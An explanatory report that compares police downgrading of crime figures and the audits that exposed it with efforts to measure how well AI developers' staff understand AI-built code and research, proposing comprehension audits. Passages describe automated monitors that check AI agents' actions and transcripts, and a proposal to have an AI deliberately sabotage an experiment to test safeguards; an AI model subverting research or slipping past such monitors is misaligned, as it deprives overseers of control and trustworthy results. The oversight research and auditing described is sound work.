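The department accepted all five of their recommendations and is creating a new review branch, but it declined to have the branch compare emergency calls with crime reports. It argued that call operators are not trained in the city's criminal law, so their first description will often differ from an officer's conclusion. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General replied that a difference need not be an error, but that the comparison could reveal calls that never became reports, and asked the department to reconsider. In 1972, the Washington Post had found that police filed no written report on almost 40 per cent of calls about major crimes.

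### The missing second count

Police figures for 2026 are consistent with officers having stopped downgrading assaults. IBTimes UK's *'We Haven't Had a Murder in a Long Time'* (2026) reports that by 2 December, recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 36 per cent on the same period of 2025, while homicides had fallen from 121 to 90. The department had introduced compulsory training on classifying crimes in February, and its commanders knew that several bodies were examining their reports. But armed assaults may actually have become more common, and the figures are preliminary.

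The number of endangerment cases would help distinguish these explanations. If it fell by about as much as assaults rose, officers were probably just recording the same kind of incident under a different heading. If both rose, there was probably more shooting. The daily count doesn't include endangerment, so readers can't use it to make this comparison.

Researchers in the 1970s were better off in this respect because the FBI collected the number of thefts below $50, even though it left them out of its index. It gave Seidman and Couzens the monthly figures, so they could see small thefts rise as large ones fell. If a daily count showed armed assaults falling from 1,000 to 800 and endangerment rising from 100 to 300, anyone could ask whether 200 assaults had been downgraded. A developer reporting a comprehension score could likewise report how much AI-built work it had left out.

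The other solution is to count everything. In January 1973 the FBI began including thefts of any value in its index, so officers no longer had a reason to write $49 on a report to keep a theft out. But Seidman and Couzens pointed out that, because the index was unweighted, the theft of a 15-cent candy bar now counted as much as any other crime in it. The change also made their method for detecting undervalued thefts obsolete.

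## How is misclassification found, and what do audits miss?

Auditors usually look for misclassified crimes by re-reading crime reports. This works when an officer describes one offence and records another, but not when he writes no report or leaves out the detail that made the offence serious. Other methods catch some of those cases, though most show only that the figures look wrong, not why. Even New York's audits, which one reviewer called the most robust in the country, could do little about an officer who set out to falsify the record.

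### The New York committee of 2013

In January 2011 Commissioner Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the NYPD audited its crime figures. One of them, Robert Morvillo, died during the review. The other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, completed the 60-page report, which the department released in July 2013, about two years late. They had no subpoena power and, as Silverman and Eterno point out, they reviewed the auditing system without examining the crime reports themselves.

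The department's Quality Assurance Division audited precincts by re-reading some of their reports and checking whether each was classified correctly. It checked reports in minor categories, such as petit larceny and lost property, as well as serious ones, to find felonies that officers had classified too low. The error rate in 2010 was 1.6 per cent overall and 2.1 per cent for robbery, according to *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013).

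Even these low rates can leave many felonies uncounted, because police record many more minor incidents than serious ones. If a city has 100,000 reports of petty theft and lost property, and 2 per cent of them are really grand larcenies, 2,000 felonies are missing from the felony count. If the city has recorded 40,000 grand larcenies, that total is 5 per cent too low.

The committee applied the audits' error rates to the whole city and estimated that the department could have added more than 2,000 grand larcenies to its 2009 total, according to Morganteen (2013). DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives estimates of 619 felony assaults missing from the 2009 total of more than 16,000, and 782 missing from the 2010 total. Because the department had published its annual totals without correcting for errors in the lesser categories, the committee concluded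 that misclassification "may have an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates".

The effect on the trend was smaller, because there were errors in both years.

| | Reported change, 2009 to 2010 | Change after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections make 2010 look worse, but none by as much as one percentage point.

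Kelley and McCarthy called the audits "robust" and "professional", and the auditors were good at finding mistakes in the reports they read. But they looked mostly for human error, and the committee found "few other procedures in place that control the various avenues of potential manipulation". It cited the 81st Precinct, where supervisors had pressed officers not to take reports at all, a practice that leaves no report for auditors to sample.

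Some manipulation left traces on paper. *Here's why the NYPD changes your stolen property to lost property* describes a desk officer who scratched out the values of stolen items to bring the total below $1,000. A more careful officer would have written the lower values in the first place, and an auditor would have seen nothing odd.

The department also made poor use of what the audits found. If a precinct misclassified many larcenies, the auditors did not check its larcenies more closely in the next audit. The department promised to retrain officers who made "egregious" errors but had no way of tracking whether it had done so. Auditors found at least 800 misclassifications in roughly 2009 to 2011, though many were presumably honest mistakes. In the decade from 2002, the department brought only 20 cases, against 53 officers, and disciplined about 30 of them. The committee thought press coverage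 of Schoolcraft had helped deter deliberate misclassification.

### Re-reading assaults in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, journalists were the first to recheck crime records on a large scale. The Los Angeles Police Department says it gave them access to more than 94,000 records. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD watchdog to launch broad inquiry into misclassified crime stats* (2014) reports that they found police had misclassified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013. Almost all were aggravated assaults, and the official count of those should have been nearly 14 per cent higher.

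LAist reports that when the newspaper had its judgements checked, outside experts agreed with the reporters in 90 per cent of a sample of cases, and the police agreed in 89 per cent of 200 cases. In one of the crimes, a woman poured boiling water on her sleeping boyfriend.

Alex Bustamante, the inspector general who oversees the city's police, then examined seven years of reports. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015) explains how his staff chose the reports. The police database held short codes describing how each crime was committed, such as "Brandishes Weapon" or "Choked/Uses Chokehold", along with the type of weapon and a written summary. The staff searched for reports that had codes like these but that the police had filed as minor crimes. For choking cases, they also searched the summary for words such as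 "strangled" and "throat". About 2,500 reports a year matched, and the staff drew a random sample of 2,345 from them.

A search like this finds only the cases that the staff thought to look for, so they also drew 1,550 reports at random from the remaining simple assaults, for a total of 3,895. They were able to obtain 3,856 of these and compared what the officers had written with the FBI's definitions. Because they had deliberately included many suspicious reports, they weighted the results to reflect how common each kind of report was.

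They estimated that about 9 per cent of the assaults recorded as simple were really aggravated. Simple assaults outnumbered aggravated ones by three or four to one, so this error greatly reduced the aggravated count. Together with a few cases filed under kidnapping and other headings, it led police to undercount aggravated assaults by about 3,700 a year. The true number was on average 36 per cent higher than the recorded one, with estimates for single years ranging from 30 to 45 per cent.

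Bustamante's staff did not check for simple assaults recorded as aggravated. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Crime Classification Audit* (2015) tested both aggravated and simple assaults, and found that about 6 per cent of those recorded as aggravated were really simple. Allowing for these errors reduces the shortfall from 36 to 30 per cent of the recorded figure.

An internal police audit in 2012 had already found that 3 per cent of the cases it examined were wrongly in the minor category, which made that month's tally of aggravated assaults about 10 per cent too low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD records reveal flaws in crime reporting*. The auditors in 2015 put the effect on serious assaults at 19 per cent, which Bustamante recalculated as 23 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD continued to misclassify serious attacks last year, audit finds*. The auditors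 still concluded that the department "did well with classifying crime", but a police commissioner, Robert Saltzman, said an error rate of 20 per cent did not strike him as doing well.

Correcting the errors visibly changed the crime figures. *LAPD Misclassified Nearly 1,200 Crimes* (2014) reports that aggravated assaults rose by 12 per cent in the first half of 2014, after the police had tightened their standards. By early 2015 the estimated shortfall had halved to 18 per cent. The department was then reporting a 27 per cent rise in aggravated assaults for 2015, but Bustamante's staff projected a rise of 13 per cent after adjusting both years for missing cases. They found no statistically significant change in the error rate for earlier years, so the reported trend up to 2014 was roughly right even though the level was far too low.

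Both the re-reading and the word search depended on what officers had chosen to write. About 3 per cent of the reports had too little detail to classify the crime, such as a report that someone "struck" the victim with a "stick", and Bustamante's staff left these under the minor heading. They did the same with reports that the victim was "choked" if the officer hadn't described how it was done or its effects.

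### Starting from the call

Auditors can find crimes that police never wrote up by starting from records made before police decided what to write, usually records of emergency calls. This is called upstream sampling.

Suppose 1,000 people call the police about real robberies. Officers write no report for 100 of them, record 90 as larceny and the other 810 as robbery. An auditor who re-reads only the robbery reports will find no errors. One who also re-reads the larceny reports may find the 90, if the officers described what really happened. To find the other 100, an auditor has to start from the calls. The inspectors in England and Wales did this, so they could estimate that police were failing to record 19 per cent of reported crimes.

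Truthout's *NYPD Leave Offenses Off the Books to Keep Crime Rates Down* describes two New Yorkers whose cases an audit that re-reads reports would probably have missed. A Ms Davis said nobody came to interview her or look for footage from nearby cameras. She assumed the police were too lazy to take a report. Sandra Ung's wallet disappeared in a Starbucks, and she told the police she thought someone had stolen it. A few days later she got a copy of the report and found that the police had recorded the wallet as lost property, "missing in an unknown manner". An auditor reading that report would have seen a description that matched its classification.

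Ung discovered the problem because she asked for a copy of her report. The New York committee recommended that precincts record such requests because they sometimes reveal downgrading. But most victims have no reason to ask for a copy, and few would know which crime category was correct.

Call records also leave out victims who are turned away at a station counter or who never contact the police. A call-taker may choose the wrong label, so an auditor who looks only at calls labelled "robbery" will miss some robberies. The first description of a crime is also often rough, and the Washington police objected on these grounds when the D.C. Office of the Inspector General proposed this check.

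### Counts that should move together

Comparing police figures with other counts can show auditors where to look. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Audit of the NOPDs UCR Reporting of Robbery* (2014) chose robbery because the city's figure for 2012 was 46 per cent lower than in 24 other cities with the highest crime rates. New Orleans may really have had less robbery, so the comparison justified an audit but did not show misclassification. The auditors found that police had changed the codes on some calls without documenting why.

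Counts that the police do not control are more useful, such as the hospital and insurance records researchers have used in New York. Their main weakness is that they cover only some crimes and victims. Prosecutors' charges are another possible check. An article republished by Communities United for Police Reform, an advocacy group, mentions 102 cases in 2011 that prosecutors had upgraded to felonies. But prosecutors generally see a case only after an arrest, and most thefts never lead to one.

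Police can also move crimes into a neighbouring category, which should then grow. Reports of lost property in New York rose by 44 per cent from 1997 to 2004, according to The Village Voice's *Something's Missing*. The newspaper suspected that officers were recording thefts as losses. That is plausible, but people may also have been carrying more things worth reporting, such as mobile phones. We can't tell which from the total, because a stolen phone recorded as lost adds one report, just as a lost phone does.

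The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Improper Classification of Crime Reporting* (2013) had better evidence, because its investigators looked at individual cases. Over seven months, police in one district had recorded at least 177 missing wallets and purses as "lost or stolen" or "miscellaneous" instead of as thefts. In each case somebody later used the owner's bank cards, which is a crime even if the wallet or purse was lost rather than stolen.

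### Cases just below a threshold

When a rule has a numerical threshold, an auditor can look for unusually many cases just on the convenient side of it. Suppose the threshold is $1,000 in stolen goods. The number of thefts should fall fairly smoothly as their value rises, so a city might expect 200 thefts worth between $800 and $899, then 190, 180 and 170 in the next three $100 bands. If its records show 200, 270, 100 and 170, about 80 thefts seem to have been moved from just above the threshold to just below it.

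Seidman and Couzens, and later Smith and Purtell, tested totals above and below the line. Testing individual values is more precise because it shows whether the extra cases lie close to the line.

Reported losses can cluster just below $1,000 for innocent reasons. Shops sell a lot of phones and laptops for $999, and owners may report the price they paid. An auditor can test this by looking at a place where the legal threshold is, say, $1,500. If losses there also cluster at $999, the reason is probably the price tag. A change in the threshold is a better test. If a legislature raises it and the cluster moves to just below the new threshold, prices can't easily explain the move.

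This test misses officers who vary their false valuations. If they value $2,500 bicycles at anything from $300 to $900, the cases will be too spread out to form a cluster. The test also misses stolen bicycles that officers record as lost, and it can't detect downgraded assaults, which have no dollar value.

### What insiders know

None of these methods shows what a supervisor said to an officer. Insiders sometimes can, as Schoolcraft did with his tapes. They can also point auditors to reports that look normal, because they know which details somebody left out.

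Officers who report downgrading usually provide poor evidence of how common it is. Sergeant Robert Borrelli gave the Quality Assurance Division about a dozen reports from the 100th Precinct in Queens, saying that supervisors there routinely downgraded felonies. Investigators found that four of 12 were misclassified but found no wrongdoing, according to ABC11's *Cmsr. Kelly speaks out on crime stats investigation*. Commissioner Kelly called the allegations unsubstantiated. The four errors support part of what Borrelli said, but they don't show that anyone misclassified the reports on purpose. Because Borrelli picked the reports himself, they also can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the precinct's files.

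Insiders also have good reasons to keep quiet. Borrelli's superiors transferred him to the Bronx immediately after he made his allegations, and the department suspended Schoolcraft and another officer who had made recordings, Adyl Polanco, according to Silverman and Eterno. The officers and commanders interviewed by the 2013 committee all said they felt no pressure from superiors to manipulate reports. Eterno told Morganteen that the department had picked the four precincts they came from. These serving officers had more to lose by admitting to pressure than the retired officers who answered Eterno's anonymous survey, but a retired officer with a grudge also risks little by exaggerating.

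### Which way do the errors run?

The direction of the errors is the most useful clue that police were under pressure to downgrade crimes. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, so the one-sided errors in Washington's theft reports looked suspicious.

Careless classification can make crime look worse when minor cases outnumber serious ones. Suppose a city has 1,000 serious assaults and 3,000 minor ones, and careless officers put 5 per cent of each under the wrong heading. They record 50 serious assaults as minor and 150 minor ones as serious, so the official number of serious assaults is 1,100 instead of 1,000.

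In a hypothetical second city with the same assaults, officers record 200 serious ones as minor and only 30 minor ones as serious, so the official count of serious assaults is 830. The two cities have similar overall error rates, 5 per cent in the first and 5.75 per cent in the second, so an auditor who reports only the overall rate can't tell them apart. But officers in the second city misclassify 20 per cent of serious assaults and 1 per cent of minor ones.

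Auditors should also be careful about which total they divide by. In the second city, 6.3 per cent of the assaults recorded as minor were really serious, and 3.6 per cent of those recorded as serious were really minor. These percentages are fairly close, which hides most of the imbalance between downgrading and upgrading. In Los Angeles the figures were about 9 and 6 per cent. Converted in the same way, they imply that police there classified roughly 28 per cent of all aggravated assaults too low and about 2 per cent of simple assaults too high.

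An auditor also has to sample reports filed as serious assaults, because anyone who reads only those filed as minor assaults will find only downgrades. The sample must also contain enough errors to distinguish bias from chance. If upgrades and downgrades were equally likely, at least eight out of ten errors would still be downgrades about one time in 18.

Busy officers may also err towards the lesser offence even if they don't care about the crime figures. Vital City's *Why the actual state of crime might be worse than initially trumpeted* (2026) notes that felonies bring more paperwork, compulsory investigations and attention from supervisors. An officer near the end of his shift might well decide that a doubtful felony is a misdemeanour.

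Los Angeles shows that errors can run heavily in one direction without proof that pressure caused them. Until 2015 the department generally didn't count threatening someone with a weapon as aggravated assault, and these threats made up about 27 per cent of the misclassified cases that Bustamante's staff found. Officers named crimes according to California law, which defined serious injury more narrowly than the FBI did. In domestic violence and child abuse cases, they were supposed to record whether the assault was simple or aggravated, but from 2008 to 2013 they left this out of more than three-quarters of the reports, and clerks often entered "simple". About 70 per cent of the staff the department surveyed had received little or no training in the FBI's rules.

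The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General attributed most of the errors to such causes, and only a small number to individual officers. But it didn't try to separate the two precisely, and a few downgrades had no apparent explanation. Pressure could also have worked indirectly, since commanders who answer for their crime figures have little reason to question a misunderstanding that keeps those figures low.

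Late information can also push corrections in one direction. New York police announce each month's figures within days and revise them as they learn more. Vital City compared 95 monthly totals, from 2018 to November 2025, with later versions and found that every one had gone up, by 2.7 per cent on average. Some of these increases are unavoidable. A shooting victim may die weeks later, or a hospital may find that an assault victim's jaw is broken, which turns a misdemeanour into a felony. Car theft figures are usually revised down, because some owners discover that the city has towed their cars.

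These revisions affect the reported trend because the department compares each new month's first figure with the corrected figure for a year earlier. If there were really 1,000 crimes every month and the first count always found 974, the police could announce a 2.6 per cent fall every month. In the second quarter of 2025 they announced a fall of 3.4 per cent, which later shrank to 0.5 per cent (Lane, 2026, *Crime is mostly down in NYC, but the NYPD’s audited stats often*). The department replied that it labels the figures as preliminary in its releases, and that independent units within the force check some 300,000 complaints.

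Revisions to subway crime have grown much faster, from an average of 2.2 per cent in 2018 to 2022 to 11.2 per cent in 2025. In March 2025 the department removed Captain Steven Hyland from a transit command in Queens over allegations that he had told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify complaints. It confirmed that a "handful" of reports were intentionally misclassified, but said they had little effect on the district's figures. More downgrading could explain the larger revisions, but so could an influx of officers new to transit crime. An increase in corrections can also be a good sign, because stricter auditing finds more errors.

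Comparing offences that have targets with offences that don't, as in England and Wales, can help show whether officers downgrade crimes because of pressure to meet targets or because of laziness. If officers downgrade felonies much more often when the offence is on the Compstat list, avoiding paperwork is a weaker explanation. A rise in downgrading around the time a commander's figures are due may also point to pressure, since tiredness has no obvious connection with that date.

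Pressure can also lead officers to overstate crime. One officer told the New York committee that he might inflate his figures at the end of the year or before a milestone, because a very low number would lead his superiors to expect more of him. Laziness can't easily explain that, but if he also downgraded crimes earlier in the year, the two kinds of error could cancel out in an annual audit and wrongly make him look only careless.

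## What do AI developers count now, and who has proposed counting human understanding?

AI developers publish figures for how much of their code and research AI systems produce, but none has published how much of that work its staff understand. Researchers have proposed ways to find out, the most detailed of which is an oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of work. Nobody has tried such an examination at an AI company.

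### How much of the code does AI write?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the clearest definition. It says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. (To merge code is to accept it into the shared body of programs that a company's engineers work on.)

According to a footnote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company divides the number of lines of code it can attribute to Claude by the total number of lines, counting only code merged to production. Claude also wrote some of the lines not attributed to it, and other software generated some automatically, so people typed less than a fifth of the merged code.

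Journalists took different figures from the same document. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses the lower figure, while The Decoder put "over 90" in its headline. The higher figure probably comes from Anthropic's leaders, who have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90 per cent or more of the company's code, including scripts and experimental code that the 80 per cent figure leaves out. Experimental code matters for a measure of understanding because a researcher may run a script once, delete it, and still rely on the result when deciding how to train the next model.

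Google's figure is harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a 2026 keynote that 75 per cent of new code at the company was AI-generated and approved by engineers. That wording doesn't specify whether Google counts characters, lines or whole changes, or how it treats a line that an engineer has partly rewritten. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Google figure of 50 per cent. The rise may well be real, but without a definition outsiders can't tell whether Google counted the same things both times. An engineer's approval also doesn't show that he understood the code.

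The choice of unit alone can change such a figure by several percentage points. Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces of AI in open-source projects. In the second quarter of 2026, they found traces in 16.8 per cent of the changes that programmers submitted, but those changes contained 22.5 per cent of the submitted lines. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has said that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code. His figure doesn't show that OpenAI relies on AI more than Google does, since the two companies may be counting different things.

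Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that code, the typical engineer was merging about 6.4 times as much Claude-written code per day as their total daily output in 2024. This estimate is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, but it suggests why Anthropic now describes human code review as a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it is merged.

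### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index covering all of its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL0 as work without any AI and AL5 as work with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises.

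By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The 90 per cent includes the 26 per cent that Claude led, so more than 64 per cent of the work was at AL3 itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* makes this easy to miss, because it says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90 per cent.

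By this index, therefore, about a quarter of Anthropic's research is AI-built if the term starts at AL4, and more than nine-tenths is if it starts at AL3.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Neither Mint nor Business Today defines a unit of work, so their readers can't tell whether a month-long project counts for more than an afternoon's repair.

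Outsiders have begun to check some of what Anthropic says about its progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR studied the speed of progress, which is weak evidence of whether the staff can follow it.

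Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. That month it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of those to people.

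Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see roughly one in every one or two million by this route. Staff presumably read many more in their own work. But the monitors check for dangerous behaviour, and an agent can behave well while producing code that nobody at the company understands.

OpenAI released similar measures in September 2026. Bodkin and colleagues list them as staff productivity, the speed of experiments, how much researchers use coding agents for different kinds of work, and how well agents do on individual tasks. OpenAI reports how often the agents succeed at tasks of different estimated lengths and how often a person has to intervene.

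Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest of these to a measure of understanding. But a researcher may intervene because he has read the code and found a flaw, or he may just tell the agent to try again after the program crashes. Anthropic's success rates are similarly ambiguous. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Claude has probably improved a great deal, but the success rate could also rise because engineers have stopped reading its code and so correct it less often.

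### Proposals to measure oversight

Some evidence suggests that using AI can reduce understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Engineers who already know a codebase well may not be affected in the same way. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

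Chan and colleagues proposed metrics in March 2026 to track how far companies have automated AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. If 1,000 AI-written changes a month need a careful human reading, and the staff have the time and expertise to read 800 but read only 600, the gap is 400. Hiring more reviewers might not close it, since the company isn't fully using the ones it has.

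Automation could widen or narrow this gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check it, but they may gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start by tracking how researchers spend their time, how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what permissions AI systems have. Counting incidents in which an AI system subverts the research process would take more effort. The most demanding metric is a retrospective, in which the company collects defects in its work and examines how much human and automated review each one received. Chan and colleagues would regard it as a serious warning if defects were rising while staff were leaving more high-stakes decisions to AI. They want governments to set up confidential reporting for some of the metrics, because companies may not want to publish them.

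Bodkin and colleagues object that a retrospective provides a warning only after something has gone wrong, and that none of these metrics has a threshold at which a company must act. Chan and colleagues also propose directing an AI system to sabotage an experiment to see whether the company's safeguards catch it. This tests the automated safeguards more than whether the staff understand the work.

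Lin and colleagues, in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (2026), come closer to measuring understanding directly. They argue that human oversight becomes empty when understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They propose testing people periodically without AI help and requiring institutions to take corrective action if the results are too low. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the proposal does not specify how an AI developer would apply it or what the developer would have to stop doing after a poor result.

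Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Several still doubted that red lines, or any fixed thresholds, could work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger. It is reasonable to worry about a pass mark for understanding for the same reason.

### How a comprehension audit works

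Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work can explain it. If they can't, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on it until they can.

The auditors would preferably come from outside the company and work inside it for months. They need expert technical knowledge of the field and access to the company's code, documents and plans. They audit "contributions", such as a completed experiment or a change in how the company trains a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes, and whoever directed the work answers for all of it, however much of it AI produced. The auditors choose which contributions to audit, and can pick one because it is important, because review of the team's code has declined, or at random.

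Random selection makes it possible to calculate how many audits they need. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this to work out the following numbers.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
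| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25 per cent of contributions were failing, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure, which could alert a company to the problem. They would be much less useful for estimating the failure rate. If four of the 17 failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 per cent. The company would need many more audits to publish a comprehension indicator that could be usefully compared from one quarter to the next.

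The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code, the experimental results and the records of how people made decisions. At this stage they may drop an audit if the risk is low or the records already show that people understood the work, but they must explain why in a report. They may not drop one they selected at random.

The auditors then give the team short notice of a meeting, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. The company proposes attendees, and the auditors check the names against the history of the work and can require others to come. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

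The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and follow up on the answers. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the auditors are assessing what they understood when they approved it.

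Some aspects of the work require deeper knowledge than others.

| Understanding required | Aspects of the work |
| --- | --- |
| Deep | Its design, how the code behaves, and what process the team followed |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does |

The last row reflects the fact that nobody can fully explain the behaviour of a large AI model. No one person has to know everything, but at least one member of the team must be able to give an adequate answer about each important aspect.

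A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts of the work and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough to fail. In a fictional example, which Claude drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well. When asked about test runs that stop early, he says the software excludes them. A colleague looks at the code and finds that it gives them the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

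The test doesn't require good research. In another invented case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, reruns the benchmark and uses the new result without a sound reason for discarding the old one. He passes because he can explain what he did and recognises the weakness when the auditors point it out.

After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. An executive is responsible for getting this done. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

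The team or its managers can appeal to a review board that also oversees the auditors. The board can order a new audit by different people, but Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team doesn't gain time to prepare. The pause stays in force during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues don't want a failure to affect anyone's performance review or lead to discipline, whereas commanders under Compstat feared for their posts. But a failure could still delay a product, so managers would have good reason to want a pass. The auditors might want one too, if they depend on the company for income or continued access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

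The proposed pilot would run 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company's systems. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, then compare notes to see whether they agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. The results would not bind the company. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if every team passed, the pilot wouldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too easy.

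### Do people still review the code?

Engineers usually learn what their colleagues' code does by reviewing it. To see whether code review was declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the AI tools they could detect came into use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged "pull requests" (sets of changes proposed by a programmer) in each of these quarters.

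Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The share of merged requests reviewed by another person stayed at around 80 per cent for requests without detectable AI use. It was typically about eight points lower for requests with detectable AI use, but the difference disappeared when projects were weighted by their number of core contributors.

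The amount reviewers wrote fell much more. In early 2024 they left about four comments on specific passages for every 1,000 lines they reviewed. By June 2026 they left about 1.4 where there were signs of AI use and 1.8 where there weren't. The mix of projects changed over the period, but the decline was similar in the 332 projects that were active throughout.

This is good evidence that reviewers now write less about each line, but weaker evidence that they pay less attention. A reviewer who leaves four comments on a 1,000-line change, and later four on a 2,000-line change, has halved his comments per line but may be working just as hard. Automated reviewers may also catch small mistakes that people used to point out. Still, someone who spreads the same attention over twice as much code will probably understand less of it.

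The comparison between code written with and without AI is less reliable than the change over time. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the group without detectable AI use must include some AI-written code. Practices inside AI companies may also differ from those in open-source projects.

The sharpest fall was among 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", each of which had at least 300 requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged requests in early 2024, but fewer than 30 per cent by the spring of 2026. In projects active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40 per cent. The accounts' share of all merged requests rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent over the same period. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone and didn't check how much of the code came from AI.

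Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors use figures like these to decide where to look. A fall in comments would be a reason to audit a team. Auditors would not pass a team for having a steady review rate, because a reviewer can approve code without understanding it.

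## How could an AI developer raise a comprehension score by changing what counts as AI-built?

An AI developer could raise its comprehension score by moving work that its staff don't understand out of the AI-built category. Police have similarly recorded robberies and assaults as lesser crimes, but it is an inference that AI developers could do the same. No developer publishes a comprehension score, so outsiders couldn't have caught one manipulating it. The examples below are invented unless they name a real company.

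Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI-built components and its staff understand 400 of them, a score of 40 per cent. It then stops counting 500 of the other 600 as AI-built. The score rises to 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent, though the staff understand no more than before.

If the staff understand U components out of N, and the developer wants a score of T, it has to exclude

N − U/T

components, provided that nobody understands any of the ones it excludes. In this example, going from 40 to 50 per cent takes 200 exclusions, but going from 80 to 90 takes only 56 more. A developer whose staff understood 880 of 1,000 components could reach a pass mark of 90 per cent by excluding 23, and could probably find a respectable reason for each one.

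The score can also rise while understanding gets worse. Suppose the developer builds much more the following year, and its staff can't keep up.

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-built components | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Components that staff understand | 400 | 600 |
| Components that nobody understands | 600 | 1,400 |
| Share of all components understood | 40% | 30% |
| Components ruled out of scope | 0 | 1,000 |
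| Published score | 40% | 60% |

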